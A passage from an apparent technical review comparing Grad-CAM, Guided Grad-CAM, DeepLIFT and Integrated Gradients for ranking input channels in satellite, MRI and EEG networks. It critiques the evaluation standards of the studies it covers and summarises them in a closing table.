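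SSI again had the lowest deletion area for ranking whole bands on EuroSAT, at 0.104. The rank-1 map scored 0.139 and Integrated Gradients 0.143, with uncertainties of about 0.02. The rank-1 map ranks bands only by masking them one at a time, so it needed just 14 forward passes to rank these bands about as well as Integrated Gradients did. On burn scars, Integrated Gradients did better than the rank-1 map, at 0.272 against 0.317.

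#### Agreement with physical knowledge

Ma and colleagues also measured hit rates, the share of physically expected bands that appear among a method's top-ranked bands. For burn scars, they expected red and two shortwave infrared bands. SSI's top three bands included 60% of these, compared with 42% for both Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. A random ranking would include 50% on average.

Hit rates measure agreement with remote-sensing knowledge, so a method can score low and still be faithful to a model that has learned something else. For example, burned land reflects little near-infrared light, so Ma and colleagues left that band off the expected list. But a model can use the low reading as evidence of burning. With a mean baseline, a faithful method would then give near-infrared a positive attribution, which could push an expected band out of the top three.

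The comparison includes no scores for Grad-CAM, but *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) tests both Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT on satellite images. Which method does best depends on the data set and the measure. In one faithfulness test, IROF, DeepLIFT did best on BigEarthNet, Grad-CAM on a second data set and Occlusion on a third. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT both averaged 0.61 across the three. Grad-CAM did best in nearly all the localization tests. But IROF removes whole segments of an image with all their bands, and localization tests compare locations in the image, so neither measures whether a method finds the right band.

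### Four MRI sequences

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested 16 methods, including all four compared here. Their network graded brain tumors as low or high with an average accuracy of 87.8%, using four MRI sequences: T1, T1 with a contrast agent (T1C), T2 and FLAIR. Each sequence was an input channel, and the first convolution added the channels together.

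Jin and colleagues measured how much the network relied on each sequence by setting every possible combination of sequences to zero and recording the test accuracy. They used these accuracies to calculate a Shapley value for each sequence. They then summed each heat map's positive values by sequence and used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether the sums ranked the sequences in the same order as the Shapley values.

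This standard comes from the model itself, which is an advantage over expert opinion, but it has several weaknesses:

- The Shapley values describe the whole test set, while each heat map explains one patient. The two can differ without either being wrong.
- Networks trained on complete scans may handle zeros badly, as Bao and colleagues' microscope model did with missing channels.
- Summing only positive values discards evidence against a class.
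- With four sequences there are only six pairs to compare, so swapping two neighbors in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67.

This test can't meaningfully evaluate Grad-CAM, because copying its single map to all four sequences gives them equal totals, and rank correlation is undefined when all four values are tied.

Their second measure, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), also considers where the tumor is. If φ_m is the importance of sequence m, S_m is its heat map and L_m is the outline of the relevant region, then:

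$$\mathrm{MSFI}=\frac{1}{\sum_m\varphi_m}\sum_m\varphi_m\,\frac{\sum_{i\in L_m}S_{m,i}}{\sum_i S_{m,i}}$$

MSFI measures how much of a heat map's credit falls inside the tumor, with more weight on the more important sequences. It doesn't measure whether the map ranks the sequences correctly, because the formula divides each sequence's map by its own total. Suppose T1C has an importance of 0.8 and FLAIR 0.2, and the tumor contains 90% of the T1C map's credit and 50% of the FLAIR map's. MSFI is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Multiplying every FLAIR value by 100 would make FLAIR look far more important than T1C, but MSFI would still be 0.82. The formula therefore doesn't support Jin and colleagues' statement that a higher MSFI means a heat map is better at highlighting the important sequences. Even a Grad-CAM map copied to all four sequences could score well.

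The study also included synthetic tumors whose shape always matched the correct grade on T1C, but only with some probability on FLAIR. T1C is therefore the more informative sequence in these data, although a network could still learn to use both.

Six neurosurgeons rated the heat maps. One, who described spending 90% of the time on T1C when reading such scans, marked down a map that located the tumor well on FLAIR, saying it should have prioritized T1C. But a network may rely on FLAIR even if a surgeon wouldn't, and a faithful map would then get a poor rating. Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 methods met clinical requirements. This is a good reason not to show these maps to doctors without further checks, but it's weaker evidence about which method most accurately shows how the network uses the channels.

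Later brain-imaging studies often avoid the channel problem. *NeuroAlign* (2026) combines four kinds of brain measurement in one network, but it applies Grad-CAM to four separate networks, each trained on one kind of measurement. Each map may be reasonable for its own network, but together the maps can't show how much the combined network relies on each measurement relative to the others. The study compares these maps with those from its own method, which produces a map for each measurement within the combined network.

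### EEG with planted signals

In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) tested twelve methods on artificial recordings so that they would know where the signal was. They simulated 62 electrodes at 250 samples per second, placed signal sources inside a model of the head and calculated how strongly each source reached each electrode. They then added noise at five levels.

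Each of the three tasks had its own network. In the first, four classes differed in the timing, sign or source of a brief voltage change. In the second, the classes differed in the frequency of a burst of waves. In the third, the signals were the same in both classes, but the source was in the left hemisphere for one class and the right for the other. This task tests whether a method finds the correct electrodes. The network's accuracy on it ranged from 99.0% with the least noise to 71.7% with the most.

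| method | finding the right electrodes | finding the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | among the two best | among the three worst |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | good, but below Grad-CAM | best |
| Gradient * Input | good, but below Grad-CAM | close to DeepLIFT |
| guided backpropagation | among the three worst | good, but changed little after randomization |
| Guided Grad-CAM | among the three worst | behind DeepLIFT and Gradient * Input |

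The study did not test Integrated Gradients. One figure caption expands "IxG" as "integrated gradient", but the methods section defines it as Input × Gradient, so the figure is not evidence for Integrated Gradients.

Guided Grad-CAM did badly at finding electrodes even though Grad-CAM did well. We would expect this if its mix of channels comes entirely from guided backpropagation.

Grad-CAM could show which electrodes mattered only because the network's first five convolutional layers slid filters along time within each electrode, and the network didn't combine the 62 electrodes until the sixth. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal warn that many EEG networks combine the electrodes in an early layer, and that Grad-CAM can't show which electrodes matter in those networks. Grad-CAM's performance also fell faster than that of other methods at the highest noise level.

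The scoring favors Grad-CAM too. The electrode task treated the planted signal's pattern across the scalp as the correct answer and scored each explanation by its cosine similarity to that pattern. But a network doesn't have to use every electrode that the signal reaches. Suppose the signal has a strength of 3 at electrode A and 1 at electrode B, and the network uses only B. The true attribution, (0, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the signal, while a map that copies the signal, (3, 1), scores 1.

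Grad-CAM applies the same weight to every electrode in a feature map, so its map tends to be bright wherever the signal is strong. It may therefore have outperformed DeepLIFT because it better showed where the signal was, rather than which electrodes the network used. The timing task is easier to judge because the signal was absent outside a known window, so a method that highlights other times is probably wrong.

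### Later EEG and sleep studies

More recent studies use real recordings, where nobody knows the right answer, so they usually measure how much the methods agree. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used recordings from 140 people, half with depression, and trained five networks on different subsets. Integrated Gradients and the masking methods largely agreed about which of the 19 electrodes mattered, while DeepSHAP gave a noticeably different pattern.

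The EEG result contrasts with the near tie between Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP on satellite images. The satellite study compared deletion scores, which can match even if the maps differ, while the EEG study compared the electrode patterns directly. The EEG study also averaged absolute values over time, so random noise would add to an electrode's importance instead of canceling out.

Any electrode ranking from Grad-CAM in this study needs particular care because the network, InceptionTime, combines all the electrodes in its convolutions along time, so a standard Grad-CAM map has no electrode axis. Ranking the electrodes requires an extra step, such as applying Grad-CAM's formula to the input, which could introduce errors.

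*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested large pretrained EEG models, acknowledges this problem for one of them, BrainOmni. It notes that Grad-CAM needs each token to correspond to an electrode. BrainOmni compresses the electrodes into a smaller set of hidden sources, so its Grad-CAM map can't show electrodes. The same objection should apply to EEGNet, which the study also included, because its Grad-CAM maps came from the final convolutional layer, after the network had combined the electrodes. The study found that AttnLRP gave clearer scalp maps than Grad-CAM, but clearer maps aren't necessarily more accurate.

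Two methods can rank channels similarly but disagree about when a channel matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) explained a model that detects brief awakenings in sleep recordings. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP ranked the sensors very similarly over the whole data set. DeepLIFT ranked the pulse signal second, but the two methods agreed less about when it mattered than they did for any other sensor. An engineer might therefore trust the ranking when deciding which sensors to keep, but a doctor should be more careful when using either method to explain why the model flagged a particular moment.

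Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when the methods are closely related. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) averages Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and Gradient * Input into one score, which it describes as a summary of related methods, not independent validation. All three use the same network's gradients, so they can share an error.

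### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients explain all of it. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele tested how much this difference affects comparisons. They joined four ImageNet photographs into a 2 × 2 grid and measured how much of a method's positive attribution fell on the photograph of the chosen class. They applied each method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18.

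Rao and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and Gradient * Input, applied at the input, spread their attributions over all four photographs, while Grad-CAM at the final layer looked far better. When all three were applied at the final layer, they did about equally well. Grad-CAM did poorly at early layers. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports a similar pattern for single-sequence MRI, where Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers were more diffuse and scored worse on all but one task.

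Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage at finding objects therefore comes from its easier task. Applying Integrated Gradients at the final layer wouldn't help someone interested in input channels, because it would then explain the feature maps and, like Grad-CAM, couldn't tell models P and Q apart.

Rao and colleagues blurred input-level Integrated Gradients maps for images 448 pixels wide, using a kernel 257 pixels wide. On VGG11, the blurred maps located the photographs better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual images from 0.34 to 0.80. Blurring each band's map separately would keep the channels separate and, except near the borders, leave the channel totals unchanged. Adding up attributions within grid cells, as Ma and colleagues did, has a similar effect to blurring.

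Smoothing improved Gradient * Input on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalization, which rescales each feature map using its mean and variance. Rao and colleagues suggest that centering the values scrambles the signs of the contributions.

They also built a stricter test in which each photograph had its own classifier and couldn't affect the other photographs' scores. Two of the four photographs showed the same class, but only one was connected to the chosen score. Grad-CAM highlighted both because it averages gradients over positions. Other gradient-based methods gave the disconnected photographs almost no attribution. A version of this test for channels could connect each class to only some of the bands. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients should both pass, since no gradient or multiplier would reach the other bands. The test would therefore catch serious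 errors but wouldn't distinguish between these two methods.

### What the studies can settle together

The table lists which of the four methods each study tested and its assessment of their results for channels. "Related" means the study used DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT.

| study | input channels | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | standard for channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
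| Ma and colleagues | 3, 6 or 13 bands | no | no | related | yes | masking, physical knowledge |
| Jin and colleagues | 4 MRI sequences | yes | yes | yes | yes | Shapley values from accuracy |
| Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal | 62 electrodes | yes | yes | yes | no | planted signals |
| *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* | 19 electrodes | yes | no | related | yes | agreement between methods |
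| Rao and colleagues | 3 colors | yes | no | no | yes | none, location only |

The studies agree that Grad-CAM is good at finding large regions, and that it can provide information about input channels only if the network keeps them separate up to the chosen layer. The evidence against using Guided Grad-CAM to identify important channels is more limited because it comes mainly from one simulation, but it is consistent with the theory and the randomization tests.

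We can't soundly combine these results into one ranking of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. The EEG simulation that favored DeepLIFT did not include Integrated Gradients, and the satellite comparison found no meaningful difference between Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. We also can't compare Grad-CAM's success with electrodes to SSI's success with bands, because one study judged maps by how well they resembled the signal in the data, and the other judged rankings by how much they lowered the model's score.
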